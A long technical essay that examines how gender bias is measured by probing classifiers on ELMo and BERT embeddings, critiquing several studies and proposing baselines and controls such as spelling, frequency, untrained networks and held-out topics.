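Spelling may matter more for grammatical gender. *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings* (2020) trained a neural network to classify Swedish nouns by gender from each layer of a Swedish ELMo. The network was more accurate on the spelling-based layer than on the contextual ones, and the paper concludes that the added context acted like noise. But the test set was a random 10% of about 10,000 noun vectors, so a noun that occurred in several sentences could be in both the training and test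 sets, with the same spelling-based vector each time. The network had 2,048 hidden units, enough to memorise nouns, so memorisation may explain part of the spelling layer's advantage.

### Gendered words near the test word

Basta and colleagues filtered out sentences with words like "he" and "she" when measuring direct bias, but they don't report doing so for the SVM. If the random sentence for "librarian" were "The librarian took off her glasses", ELMo's vector for "librarian" would partly reflect "her".

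This can help the SVM only if many of the sentences contain a gendered word. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) trained linear probes on six language models to tell sentences about men from sentences about women. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random male-labelled sentence above a random female-labelled one. When every sentence contained a word like "man" or "woman", the probes for all six models scored 1.000. When only 30% did, and the rest had random labels, the scores were between 0.67 and 0.72.

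Most of the drop comes from sentences with no gendered word. When neither sentence in a pair contains one, which happens in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, the probe has to guess. Half of those guesses are wrong, so even if it ranks every other pair correctly, it can score at most 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755. A curved boundary doesn't help, and in Hai and Li's experiments RBF-kernel SVMs usually did worse than linear probes.

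The gendered word also has to match the label, and it often doesn't. Zhao and colleagues counted pronouns near occupation words in ELMo's training text, a newspaper corpus of about a billion words.

| Occupations | Near "he", "his" or "him" | Near "she" or "her" | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 170,000 | 33,000 | 84% |
| Stereotypically female | 81,000 | 36,000 | 69% |

Even the stereotypically female occupations appeared with male pronouns more than twice as often as with female ones. A classifier that copied the pronoun's gender would label 84% of the male occupations correctly but only 31% of the female ones, for an average accuracy of 57%. If 30% of sentences had a pronoun and the classifier guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 52%.

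These counts cover only occupations. A word like "breastfeeding" probably has a much stronger link to "her" and "women", and names or words like "mother" are also clues. But as with word frequency, the male share would have to differ by 71 percentage points between male-labelled and female-labelled words to explain ELMo's score, and in these counts it differs by 15. Filtering the sentences might even have raised the score, since a "his" near "nurse" pushes the SVM towards the wrong label.

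### Reading the gender of the person mentioned

A probe can also be meant to detect gendered words in the sentence. Zhao and colleagues collected sentences from OntoNotes that contained an occupation and a gendered word referring to the same person. In "the engineer went back to her home", they labelled "engineer" female. They used 539 such cases for training and 62 for testing, then added a copy of each sentence with the gendered words swapped. They trained an SVM with an RBF kernel to predict the person's gender from ELMo's vector for the occupation word alone. It was right for 95.1% of the male cases and 80.6% of the female ones.

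The swapped copies make the occupation useless as a clue. For every "engineer" with "her" there is an "engineer" with "his". A static embedding would give both the same vector, so the SVM would get exactly one of the two right, for an accuracy of 50%. ELMo's much higher score must therefore come from the rest of the sentence.

That is context sensitivity, which contextual embeddings are designed to provide. The sentence identifies the engineer as a woman, so a model that encodes her gender has represented the sentence correctly. A model with no stereotypes could score 100% on this test, while one that represented every engineer as a man, whatever the sentence, would do badly. The score is therefore not evidence of the kind of bias that Gonen and Goldberg looked for, and Zhao and colleagues present it as evidence that ELMo passes gender information from one word to another.

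Zhao and colleagues write that ELMo represents male information more than 14% more accurately than female information, but the test was small. The percentages are consistent with 59 correct answers out of 62 for male cases and 50 out of 62 for female cases. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

| Cases | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 59 of 62 | 95% | 87% to 98% |
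| Female | 50 of 62 | 81% | 69% to 89% |
| Difference | 9 cases | 14.5 points | roughly 3 to 26 points |

Because the male and female cases are versions of the same sentences, the right test compares them in pairs. The paper doesn't report the paired results, but a gap this large would arise by chance between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how much the errors overlapped. The gap is probably real for this SVM, though its size is very uncertain. The scores may also be slightly too high. Zhao and colleagues tried ten values of a setting that controls how many training errors the SVM tolerates, and they report accuracy "on development data", which may mean that they chose the value using the same cases.

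A real gap could still have several causes. ELMo's training text contains 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones, so ELMo may have learned to treat "he" as the default and adjust less for "she". Or the SVM's boundary may lie too close to the female cases. If both groups are normally distributed, moving the boundary by 0.4 standard deviations would give about 90% accuracy for each, with no change to ELMo.

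The swapping may also have contributed. Most gendered mentions in OntoNotes are male, so swapping probably produced most of the female cases. Zhao and colleagues don't mention changing names for this test, and a sentence that calls John "she" would be hard for any model.

If ELMo does register women less reliably, that is unfair to women, but it's not a stereotype about engineers. A stereotype would show up as lower accuracy for "her" with "engineer" than for "her" with "nurse", and the paper doesn't separate its results by occupation.

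### Two kinds of gender in one vector

The same paper offers some evidence that ELMo stores the gender of the sentence and the gender association of the occupation in different directions. Zhao and colleagues took 400 OntoNotes sentences with a gendered word, swapped the gender, and subtracted the occupation word's vector in one version from its vector in the other. Two principal components stood out among these differences, whereas GloVe has only one for gender. When they projected occupation words from a few WinoBias sentences onto the two components, the first corresponded to the sentence's gender and the second to the occupation's gender association.

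An invented example with one coordinate for each component, positive for male, shows what this means for probes:

| Word | With "he" | With "she" |
|---|---|---|
| lawyer | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| nurse | (1, −1) | (−1, −1) |

A probe trained to predict the person's gender would use only the first coordinate. A probe trained on the 2019 labels, which mark a word as male or female regardless of the sentence, would use only the second. Both could be perfectly accurate on the same vectors, and we could not infer one probe's accuracy from the other's.

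The real vectors can't be quite as simple as those in the example, where swapping "he" for "she" changes every word by the same amount, (2, 0), so the occupation's own gender cancels out of the differences. A component found in such differences can relate to occupation only if the swap affects some occupations differently from others. The way a pronoun changes ELMo's vector for an occupation may therefore depend on the occupation's stereotype. But this is only a possibility, because Zhao and colleagues judged the second component by eye from a handful of words.

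### The Dutch BERT experiment

In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) examine whether a pronoun can override a stereotype. They chose Dutch because it has both unmarked and female-only job titles. The unmarked "verpleger" (nurse) was historically male but is now used for anyone, while "verpleegster" refers only to women.

They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words in all, so that they would know exactly what text it had learned from. Then they fitted a linear SVM to its vectors for explicitly gendered words:

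1. Choose words such as "vader" (father), "moeder" (mother), "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen). Their table lists 31 male and 31 female words. They left out "zij" (she) because it can also mean "they".
2. Take up to 200 occurrences of each word from the books, about 10,000 in total, and keep the model's final vector for each.
3. Train the SVM to separate male from female words, with all occurrences of a word in either the training or the test set.

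The SVM's accuracy started at chance, reached 68% after two passes through the training text, and levelled off just above 92% after about 20. No single coordinate was essential. The best one gave 77% accuracy by itself, but the SVM did as well without it.

The word-disjoint split is again less strict than it looks. "Moeder" also appears in the Dutch words for grandmother, mother-in-law, stepmother and godmother, and "vader", "zoon" (son) and "dochter" (daughter) have similar compounds. By the counts in the paper's table, words with one of these four stems account for 24% of the occurrences. BERT works on pieces of words, so the SVM could be trained on "moeder" and then tested on the same piece in "schoonmoeder" (mother-in-law).

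Klein and colleagues then used the SVM's direction to test job titles in 5,148 short sentences of the form "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). They took the vector of the job title, not of "zij", and counted it as correct if it fell on the side of the subject's gender. They called a job stereotypically female if women hold more than half of those jobs in the Netherlands. Accuracy was 82.5% for pro-stereotypical sentences and 43.7% for anti-stereotypical ones.

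For anti-stereotypical sentences about women, accuracy depended heavily on the form of the job title. It was 83% with a female-marked title, as in "De vrouw is een directrice" ("The woman is a director"), but 9% with the unmarked "directeur".

Klein and colleagues conclude that the model often fails to use an explicit cue like "she" and relies instead on what it learned in training, with male as the default. Their results look even starker when we convert accuracy into the share of job titles that the SVM classified as female.

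| Job title | Jobs held mostly by | Read as female, subject is a woman | Read as female, subject is a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | Women | 60% | 60% |
| Unmarked | Men | 9% | 7% |
| Female-marked | Women | 97% | not tested |
| Female-marked | Men | 83% | not tested |

For unmarked titles, switching the subject from a man to a woman did not change the result in one row and changed it by two points in the other. The type of job changed the result by about 50 points, and a female ending changed it by 37 or 74 points.

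These shares record only which side of zero a vector falls on, so they could hide smaller shifts. If "plumber" scored +2 after "he" and +0.5 after "she", the pronoun would have had a strong effect, but the SVM would classify both as male. The zero point is also questionable, because Klein and colleagues define the score for a job title without the SVM's offset b, so zero isn't necessarily the SVM's boundary. This could exaggerate or understate the male default, though it wouldn't explain why the subject matters so little.

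### Did the probe learn the gender of words or of people?

The training words could also explain these results. The SVM learned from words like "moeder", whose gender is the same in every sentence. In "the king embraced his mother", the correct answer for "mother" is female even though "king" and "his" are male. Nearby gendered words were therefore unreliable clues during training, and a good SVM would learn to ignore them and detect the gender of the word itself. When Klein and colleagues then applied it to "loodgieter" after "zij", it would have ignored "zij" too.

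On this reading, BERT might have registered the pronoun perfectly well in a direction that the SVM doesn't use, as the two components in ELMo suggest. The large effect of endings would be no surprise either. "Directrice" means a female director, so an SVM trained to detect gendered words should call it female, and the 17% of such titles it read as male are mistakes. (Some of these titles are also very rare. The list includes "vrachtwagenchauffeusse", a female truck driver, a word the model may hardly have seen.)

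The rival reading doesn't fully undermine the result. "Moeder" ("mother") is a feminine noun, but it also refers to a woman. If BERT had a single coordinate for the gender of the person a word refers to, and it worked the same way for "moeder" as for "loodgieter" ("plumber"), that coordinate would have separated the training words. The SVM would probably have used it, and "loodgieter" after "zij" ("she") should then have moved towards female. It hardly moved, so BERT doesn't mark a female plumber the way it marks a mother, at least along this direction. Klein and colleagues limit the finding to "the probed gender direction" in their abstract, and say in their limitations that it may mix word form with stereotype.

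Another SVM, trained on job titles labelled by the subject's gender, could distinguish the two readings, much as Zhao and colleagues did with ELMo. If it could separate "loodgieter" after "hij" from "loodgieter" after "zij" for jobs that were not in its training data, the job title's vector contained the pronoun's gender, and if it failed, the vector did not.

The effect of job type is harder to explain by word form. The unmarked titles have no female endings, yet the SVM classified 60% of those for mostly female jobs as female and less than 10% of the others. It picked up the implicit gender of occupations after training only on explicitly gendered words. This is better evidence of a learned association than the 2019 SVM's accuracy, because the labels come from word meanings and employment statistics, not from another embedding.

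Hai and Li found something similar in English. They applied probes trained on sentences with words like "man" and "woman" to sentences with no gendered words, such as ones about "the person" in some occupation. The probes ranked sentences about stereotypically male occupations above those about stereotypically female ones between 69% and 87% of the time, depending on the model. But the test had only 16 occupations, nine male and seven female, so the standard error is about 15 percentage points. The lowest score could easily be due to chance, though the highest probably isn't.

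They also trained probes directly on the gender-free sentences to predict the stereotype, and these scored a perfect 1.000 in every model. That result is much weaker than it sounds, because the probe could have memorised which of the 16 occupations were stereotypically male. They kept each combination of occupation and sentence pattern in either the training set or the test set, but the same occupation could appear in both with different patterns.

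### Whether larger models use the pronoun

The Dutch BERT is a small research model trained on 26 million words, about a fortieth of ELMo's training text. Better-trained models respond much more reliably to explicit cues. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested four language models on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun. When added names such as "Mary" and "John" showed whom the pronoun referred to, the models chose the occupation the names indicated in 97% to 99% of cases, even when this went against the stereotype. Without the names, they tended to choose the stereotypical occupation.

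Language models choose pronouns less reliably when a sentence about somebody else comes between a person's introduction and the pronoun. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied texts in which, for example, a technician introduced as "they" is having a bad day, a customer introduced as "she" feels energetic, and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. The model can follow the context ("they"), repeat the most recent pronoun ("she") or follow the stereotype ("he"). According to an earlier study they cite, a single sentence about another person lowers accuracy by 34%, and models do best with "he", then "she", then "they".

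To find out which of these influences a model uses, they looked for parts of its internal vectors that changed the chosen pronoun accordingly when transplanted from one text to another. They found such a part for each influence. A simple formula combining all three closely reproduced the pronoun probabilities of ten open-weight models, with a similarity between 0.915 and 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recency and stereotype mattered most. Leaving out the context term made little difference and sometimes improved the fit.

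In the transplants, the part for recency was clearly distinct, but the parts for context and stereotype overlapped, and a part learned for one often worked about as well for the other. Trinley and colleagues think this is because both attach a pronoun to the occupation, whether the text supplied the pronoun or the model learned it in training. A probe for one kind of gender in these models could therefore easily pick up some of the other. The probes in the ELMo and Dutch experiments may not be as independent as the two coordinates in the toy example suggest.

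### When gender is grammar

In Spanish and French, a probe can detect gender in words that have no connection with people. "Mesa" (table) is feminine in Spanish and "libro" (book) is masculine, and the articles and adjectives around them have to agree, so both spelling and context reveal the gender. The 99.05% accuracy that Basta and her colleagues reported for their list of grammatically gendered Spanish words therefore does not measure stereotypes.

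*Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of how grammatical gender changed between Latin and Occitan, tested how well gender could be predicted from the noun and from the rest of the sentence. Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the genders, was 0.665 with information about the noun alone, 0.929 with the sentence added, and 0.902 with the sentence but the noun hidden, where 1 is perfect. These scores suggest that the surrounding words carry more of the gender signal than the noun's form, although the paper describes the noun's form as carrying most of it. A probe on a contextual vector could reach high accuracy on this task just by detecting an article.

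Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate grammar from social meaning. They collected 5,988 Spanish and 5,998 French nouns for things, half masculine and half feminine, and put them into neutral template sentences and Wikipedia sentences. They estimated a direction for grammatical gender from the vectors of four BERT-like models and removed it, as hard debiasing removes the gender direction.

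They then measured two gaps along a separate direction based on male-associated and female-associated words. One was the gap between masculine and feminine nouns for things, which should shrink if the method removes grammar. The other was the gap within 100 pairs of job titles per language, such as "profesor" and "profesora", which should survive because those words really do differ in meaning. (They also describe measuring along the removed direction itself, but every gap there would be zero, so that can't be how they got these results.)

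| How they estimated the direction | Reduction in the gap for things | Share of the job-title gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the average masculine and feminine vectors | 93% | 82% |
| Linear SVM | 77% | 80% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 44% | 87% |

Linear discriminant analysis looks for the direction that best separates two groups relative to their spread. The simplest method, subtracting one group's average from the other's, gave the best balance. For the Spanish model BETO with template sentences, it removed 98% of the gap for things while keeping 92% of the gap for job titles.

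Before the correction, a measure built from words about men and women would have shown a gender difference between tables and books, nearly all of it due to grammar. Anyone who probed these vectors for "gender" without separating grammatical gender from meaning would have counted agreement rules as bias. Xiao and Li report no classification accuracy, so we don't know how well a probe could still have sorted the nouns after the correction. The job titles don't test implicit gender either, because "profesora" means a female teacher.

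Culture could account for more than the remaining 7% of the difference between nouns. Xiao and Li mention that Spanish writers often describe the moon, "luna", as soft and emotional, and the sun, "sol", as strong and rational. If writers tend to describe feminine nouns in general as soft and emotional, the average feminine vector reflects that association, and subtracting the grammatical direction removes it along with the grammar.

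## Checks that tell the explanations apart

An accuracy of 86% on unseen words could come from gender, topic, frequency, spelling or some mixture of them. Someone repeating the ELMo test today could separate these by changing one part of it at a time. Most of the extra runs would be cheap. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which urges researchers to compare their findings about a neural network with results from scrambled versions of it, points out that such comparisons usually require no retraining. (In the 2009 experiment behind the title, a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.)

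Each run would otherwise follow the 2019 procedure, with 1,000 training words and no word shared between the training and test sets. Only the SVM's settings would need to change, because a γ that suits 1,024 coordinates won't suit one or two.

### Giving the classifier less information

To test whether frequency explains the accuracy, the experimenter could replace each word's vector with two numbers: how often the word occurs in ELMo's training text, and how often it occurs in Google News, the source of the word2vec labels. A score near 50% would mean that frequency alone doesn't predict the labels, and a score near 86% would mean that it could explain the whole result. A score in between would show that frequency partly predicts the labels, but not that the SVM relied on it when it had the full vectors.

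To test spelling, the classifier could receive only counts of three-letter sequences, with # marking the start and end of a word:

- "diet" becomes #di, die, iet, et#;
- "diets" becomes #di, die, iet, ets, ts#.

They share three sequences, which gives a cosine similarity of 3/√(4 × 5) ≈ 0.67, while "diet" and "captain" share none. This classifier would also pick up endings like "-ing" and "-ly", which indicate a word's part of speech, and part of speech is related to the labels. So a fairly high score wouldn't mean that the list is full of words like "waitress".

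Simple baselines of this kind can come close to a probe's accuracy. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) trained linear probes on a language model's internal vectors to tell which of ten emotions a short text described. The probe on the best layer reached 63.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%.

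Testing ELMo's letter-based layer would be a separate check, although this layer also depends only on spelling. "Nurse" and "midwife" share no three-letter sequence, so a letters-only classifier can't connect them. But ELMo's training adjusted this layer to help predict words, and may have given the two words similar vectors. If letters alone scored 60% and this layer scored 84%, ELMo would have learned most of the association word by word, before using any context. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) compares ELMo with this layer to find out what context adds.

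### Scrambling the network

Basta and colleagues claim that the bias "is learned", which implies that an untrained ELMo wouldn't have it. Repeating the test on the same network with random weights would check this.

Untrained networks can do well on probing tasks. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared an untrained LSTM with a trained bidirectional language model similar to ELMo. The untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind at identifying parts of speech, and 8 points behind at assigning 1,327 more detailed grammatical labels. But when the classifier had only 1% of its training data, the untrained network did worse than every trained one, and even worse than a rule that gave each word its most common label.

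Zhang and Bowman thought that the classifier had recognised the neighbouring words in the untrained network's vectors and memorised which labels went with them. Neighbouring words were easier to identify from the untrained network's vectors than from any trained network's. The gender test has few training examples and no repeated words, so this kind of memorising should help very little. An untrained ELMo should therefore score about as well as a classifier given only the letters, because it still gives similarly spelled words such as "diet" and "diets" similar vectors. A score of 80% would seriously weaken the claim that ELMo learned the bias.

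One random network isn't enough, since some will do better than others by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing B of them and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applied this test to BERT, using 100 random versions and linear probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them.

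A further check keeps ELMo's trained letter layer and randomises only the layers above it, as *What do you learn from context?* does. Random layers can pass on information that was already there. In another experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's vectors for their names. The probes explained about 45% of the variation from the initial word vectors, and still explained 38% after those vectors had passed through randomised layers. A high gender score from the half-random ELMo would therefore suggest that ELMo had learned the association in the letter layer, not that the association is unlearned. Voita and Titov made the same comparison for other properties and found that description length clearly separated the trained ELMo from the half-random one, so it would be worth reporting alongside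 accuracy.

### Changing the words and sentences

The experimenter could match the classes for frequency by pairing each male-labelled word with an equally common female-labelled one and dropping any unpaired words. Training on fewer words lowers accuracy by itself, so the fair comparison is with an unmatched list of the same size. If frequency matters as little as the available figures suggest, accuracy should fall by about one percentage point. A fall of ten points would mean that frequency had been a major cue.

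To test whether context explains the accuracy, the first step is to use only sentences without names or gendered words like "she" and "mother", much as Basta and colleagues did for direct bias. If the SVM still scored about 86%, gendered words would not be needed to explain its accuracy.

Swapping gendered words would give a more precise answer. The SVM, trained as usual, would label "librarian" in both "The librarian took off her glasses" and "The librarian took off his glasses". The correct label is female both times because it belongs to the word, not to the person as in the swapped sentences of Zhao and colleagues. If the SVM's label changed in 2% of pairs, the pronoun would hardly matter, but if it changed in 40%, the test would largely be measuring context. The swapping needs care because "her" corresponds to "his" in "her glasses" but to "him" in "saw her". Short template sentences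 like those of Klein and colleagues avoid such problems but are less natural.

Holding out whole topics would test whether the SVM has learned anything more general than that football is male and fashion is female. It could train on words for sport and clothing, then label words for character, such as "sassy". Training on "football" would help it label "sassy" only if ELMo's vectors for the two topics share a gender association.

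A low score would be ambiguous with an RBF kernel. If γ is 1 and the squared distance from "sassy" to every training word is 10, then every kernel value K is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The sum in the SVM's formula is then close to zero, so the offset b decides the label. Character words this far from the training words would all get the same label, and the SVM would score 50% even if all the topics shared a single gender direction. A linear SVM doesn't have this problem, so the experimenter should run both.

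The result will also depend on which topics are held out. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on each of 40 sets of sentences and tested them on the others. Accuracy was related to how many words the training and test sets had in common and how similar their vectors were. Holding out each topic in turn would therefore be better than relying on one split. Guilbeault and Desikan took their subject areas from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning, and the same groups would work here.

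A harder version would test only on words whose gender association is the opposite of their topic's, such as "softball" among the sports words. If the gender SVM gave nearly all of these words their topic's usual gender, it would have learned little besides topic. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did something similar with probes that predict which capabilities a request to a language model calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for three classifiers that saw only the text.

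### Changing the labels

Human ratings would show whether the SVM predicts something that people recognise as gender. The wording of the question matters because someone can know that a job is stereotypically female without agreeing with the stereotype. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers about stereotypes because associations vary between people and cultures. Words with several meanings are also a problem, because the sentence chosen for ELMo may not use the meaning that people rated. Valentini and colleagues dropped such words from the Glasgow ratings.

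The most informative words would be those that people and word2vec label differently. If the SVM, trained on word2vec's labels, matched word2vec on most of these, it would have learned something that both sets of embeddings share but people don't perceive as gender. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) concludes that projection scores are a suitable stand-in for stereotypes on average but may be noisy for single words. The 2019 test needs a correct label for each word, so an average match isn't quite enough.

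Words from the middle of the scale would test how far the result extends beyond the extremes. If the SVM's output on ELMo has a correlation of 0.52 with the projection score, which would explain 86% accuracy on the 2019 list, its expected accuracy for words x standard deviations from the middle is

Φ(0.52x/√(1 − 0.52²)),

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. That comes to 56% at x = 0.25, 62% at 0.5, 73% at 1 and 89% at 2. A smooth rise like this would support the idea of a graded association. If accuracy were 50% up to x = 1.3 and then jumped, the SVM would probably be recognising a few distinctive groups of words.

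The last label check replaces gender altogether. "He" and "she" are used in much the same way, so a comparable direction would come from another pair of similar words, such as "coffee" and "tea". The experimenter would

1. compute w·(coffee − tea) for every word on the word2vec list;
2. label the 2,500 highest words "coffee" and the 2,500 lowest "tea";
3. train the SVM on ELMo's vectors for 1,000 of these words and test it on the others.

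The SVM would quite possibly do well on coffee and tea too. Word2vec and ELMo both learn from the words that appear near each other, so their embeddings should capture many of the same differences between words, and testing only extreme words makes any agreement look stronger. If coffee and tea also gave about 86%, the accuracy of the gender test would not be specific to gender and would mostly show that ELMo can reproduce the extremes of a word2vec direction. If a hundred such pairs averaged 65% and none exceeded 75%, gender would be unusually easy to recover from ELMo.

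Basta and colleagues compared their principal components with those of random words, but they report no such comparison for the SVM.

The experimenter has to check that scores on an "unrelated" direction are uncorrelated with the gender scores, because even a direction at right angles to he − she can give correlated scores. For example, words at (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1) each have the same score on both axes, although the axes are at right angles. Concreteness would be a poor choice because, across the 12 models that Guilbeault and Desikan tested, a word's masculinity had an average correlation of −0.174 with its concreteness. If a concreteness direction in word2vec had the same correlation with the gender score, an SVM that could detect only gender would label about 62% of the extreme words correctly. The correlation was weaker for single words (−0.085) than for phrases (−0.252), and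 the 2019 list has some of both.

### Why random labels reveal little

Random labels, the usual control for probes, are a weak check here because they test only memorising. Hewitt and Liang give the highest score to expect. If a share s of the test items are words from the training set, and there are two equally common labels, it is

s + (1 − s)/2.

A classifier that memorizes the training words' labels and guesses at random between two labels for other words has an expected accuracy of 95% when 90% of the test words also occur in training. Under a word-disjoint split, its expected accuracy is 50% whether ELMo's vectors contain a strong gender stereotype, only word frequency or pure noise, so its result can't help choose between these explanations.

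With random labels, a score well above 50% would suggest that some words had slipped into both the training and test sets. An imbalance between the classes can also raise the baseline, as when 58% of the words in a corpus are male. *Probing with Noise* (2022) measures this baseline by training the probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only how common each class is, and averaging over 50 runs.

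Random labels are a more useful check if related words share a label, so that "diet" and "diets", for example, are both randomly labelled male. If 20% of the test words have a relative in the training set, and the SVM labels all of those correctly and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is 20% + 80%/2 = 60%. The excess over 50% measures how much the SVM gains from shared stems. Keeping each word family within either the training set or the test set would remove that advantage.

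### An invented set of results

The following results are invented. They assume equal numbers of words in each class, so guessing would give 50%.

| Run (invented results) | Accuracy on unseen words |
|---|---|
| Full ELMo vectors | 86% |
| Letters only | 62% |
| Frequency only | 58% |
| Full ELMo vectors, whole topics held out | 70% |
| Full ELMo vectors, labels from an unrelated word2vec direction | 84% |

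The 86% accuracy would show that an SVM can recover word2vec's gender labels from ELMo for words it hasn't seen. The scores for letters and frequency would show that both cues were available, but that neither could produce that accuracy alone.

An accuracy of 70% on words about character, after training on words about sport and fashion, would be the best evidence for a general gender association. The drop to 70% would also show that the SVM did much better when its training set included words from the same topic. Part of that drop might only reflect a smaller or less varied training set, which the experimenter could check by leaving out the same number of words at random.

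Given the 84%, the 86% would not be a sign that gender is especially prominent in ELMo, because the 2019 runs differed by up to five points and a difference of two could easily be chance. The gender association could still be present, since ELMo could represent gender and many other distinctions about equally well.

These two results suggest holding out topics for the unrelated direction as well. If accuracy for that direction fell from 84% to 55% while accuracy for gender fell only to 70%, gender would generalize to new topics and the other direction would not. If both fell to 70%, even generalizing to new topics would not be specific to gender.

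Even with all of these results, we would need human ratings to show that people share the associations, and a test of ELMo's behaviour to show that it uses them.

### Why the baselines can't be subtracted

It is tempting to treat the invented scores as a budget. Letters are worth 12 points above guessing and frequency is worth 8, so subtracting both from 86% would leave 66% for everything else. This is wrong even if the cues are independent, because accuracies don't add up. The calculation used earlier for word frequency turns 86%, 62% and 58% into distances of 1.080, 0.305 and 0.202 from the boundary, so the other information alone would give

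√(1.080² − 0.305² − 0.202²) ≈ 1.016,

which corresponds to an accuracy of 84.5%. The SVM would lose 1.5 points without letters and frequency, not 20.

The cues probably aren't independent. Common words tend to be short, for instance, so a word's letters partly reveal its frequency, and subtracting the contributions of both cues would count the shared part twice. A baseline's score also doesn't show that ELMo's vectors contain the same information in a form the SVM can use.

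*Conditional probing* (Hewitt et al., 2021) describes a better comparison. It trains one probe on the baseline and the model's vectors together, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the vectors. The difference in performance measures what the vectors add to the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the score of a probe trained on the vectors alone penalises the vectors for lacking anything the baseline has.

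They tried both methods on ELMo, with its letter-based layer as the baseline. Ordinary subtraction showed the first LSTM layer adding 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second adding 0.16. Their method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the apparent difference between the layers came from the second layer losing information that the letter layer could supply anyway.

To predict gender, one SVM would get letters, frequency and ELMo's vector, and the other would get letters, frequency and zeros in place of the vector. If they scored 86% and 64%, ELMo would add 22 percentage points to the accuracy from letters and frequency. With an RBF kernel, the experimenter would have to scale the inputs carefully, or differences across ELMo's 1,024 coordinates would outweigh the single number for frequency.

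Another check is to examine where the probe and the baseline disagree. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) compares probes with a lookup table that gives each word its most common label from the training data. When a probe on the model Qwen3.8 27B disagreed with the table, the probe was right 51.4% of the time and the table 30.8%, so the probe was using context to correct the table. The gender task has only two labels, so one classifier is right in every disagreement, and the percentage follows from the two accuracies and the number of disagreements. The list of words they disagree on would be more informative. If ELMo's SVM beat the letters-only classifier mainly on words like "rookie" and "teammates", that would suggest topic as the explanation.

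### A rule for reporting

Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy as evidence of bias should specify the labels, split, probe and baselines they used, and what they mean by "bias". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that researchers state their uncertainty and which alternative explanations remain open.

A report of the 2019 result might read: "We labelled words by the sign of their he − she projection in word2vec and kept only those with the most extreme projections. An RBF-kernel SVM trained on ELMo's vectors for 1,000 words labelled unseen words correctly 85.56% of the time, with a range of 83.33% to 88.43% over ten runs. We compared this with the accuracy from static vectors, but not with the accuracy from spelling, word frequency or an untrained ELMo, or with the accuracy on labels from an unrelated direction. We claim a statistical association between ELMo's vectors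 and word2vec's gender direction. We have not tested whether people share this association or whether ELMo uses it."
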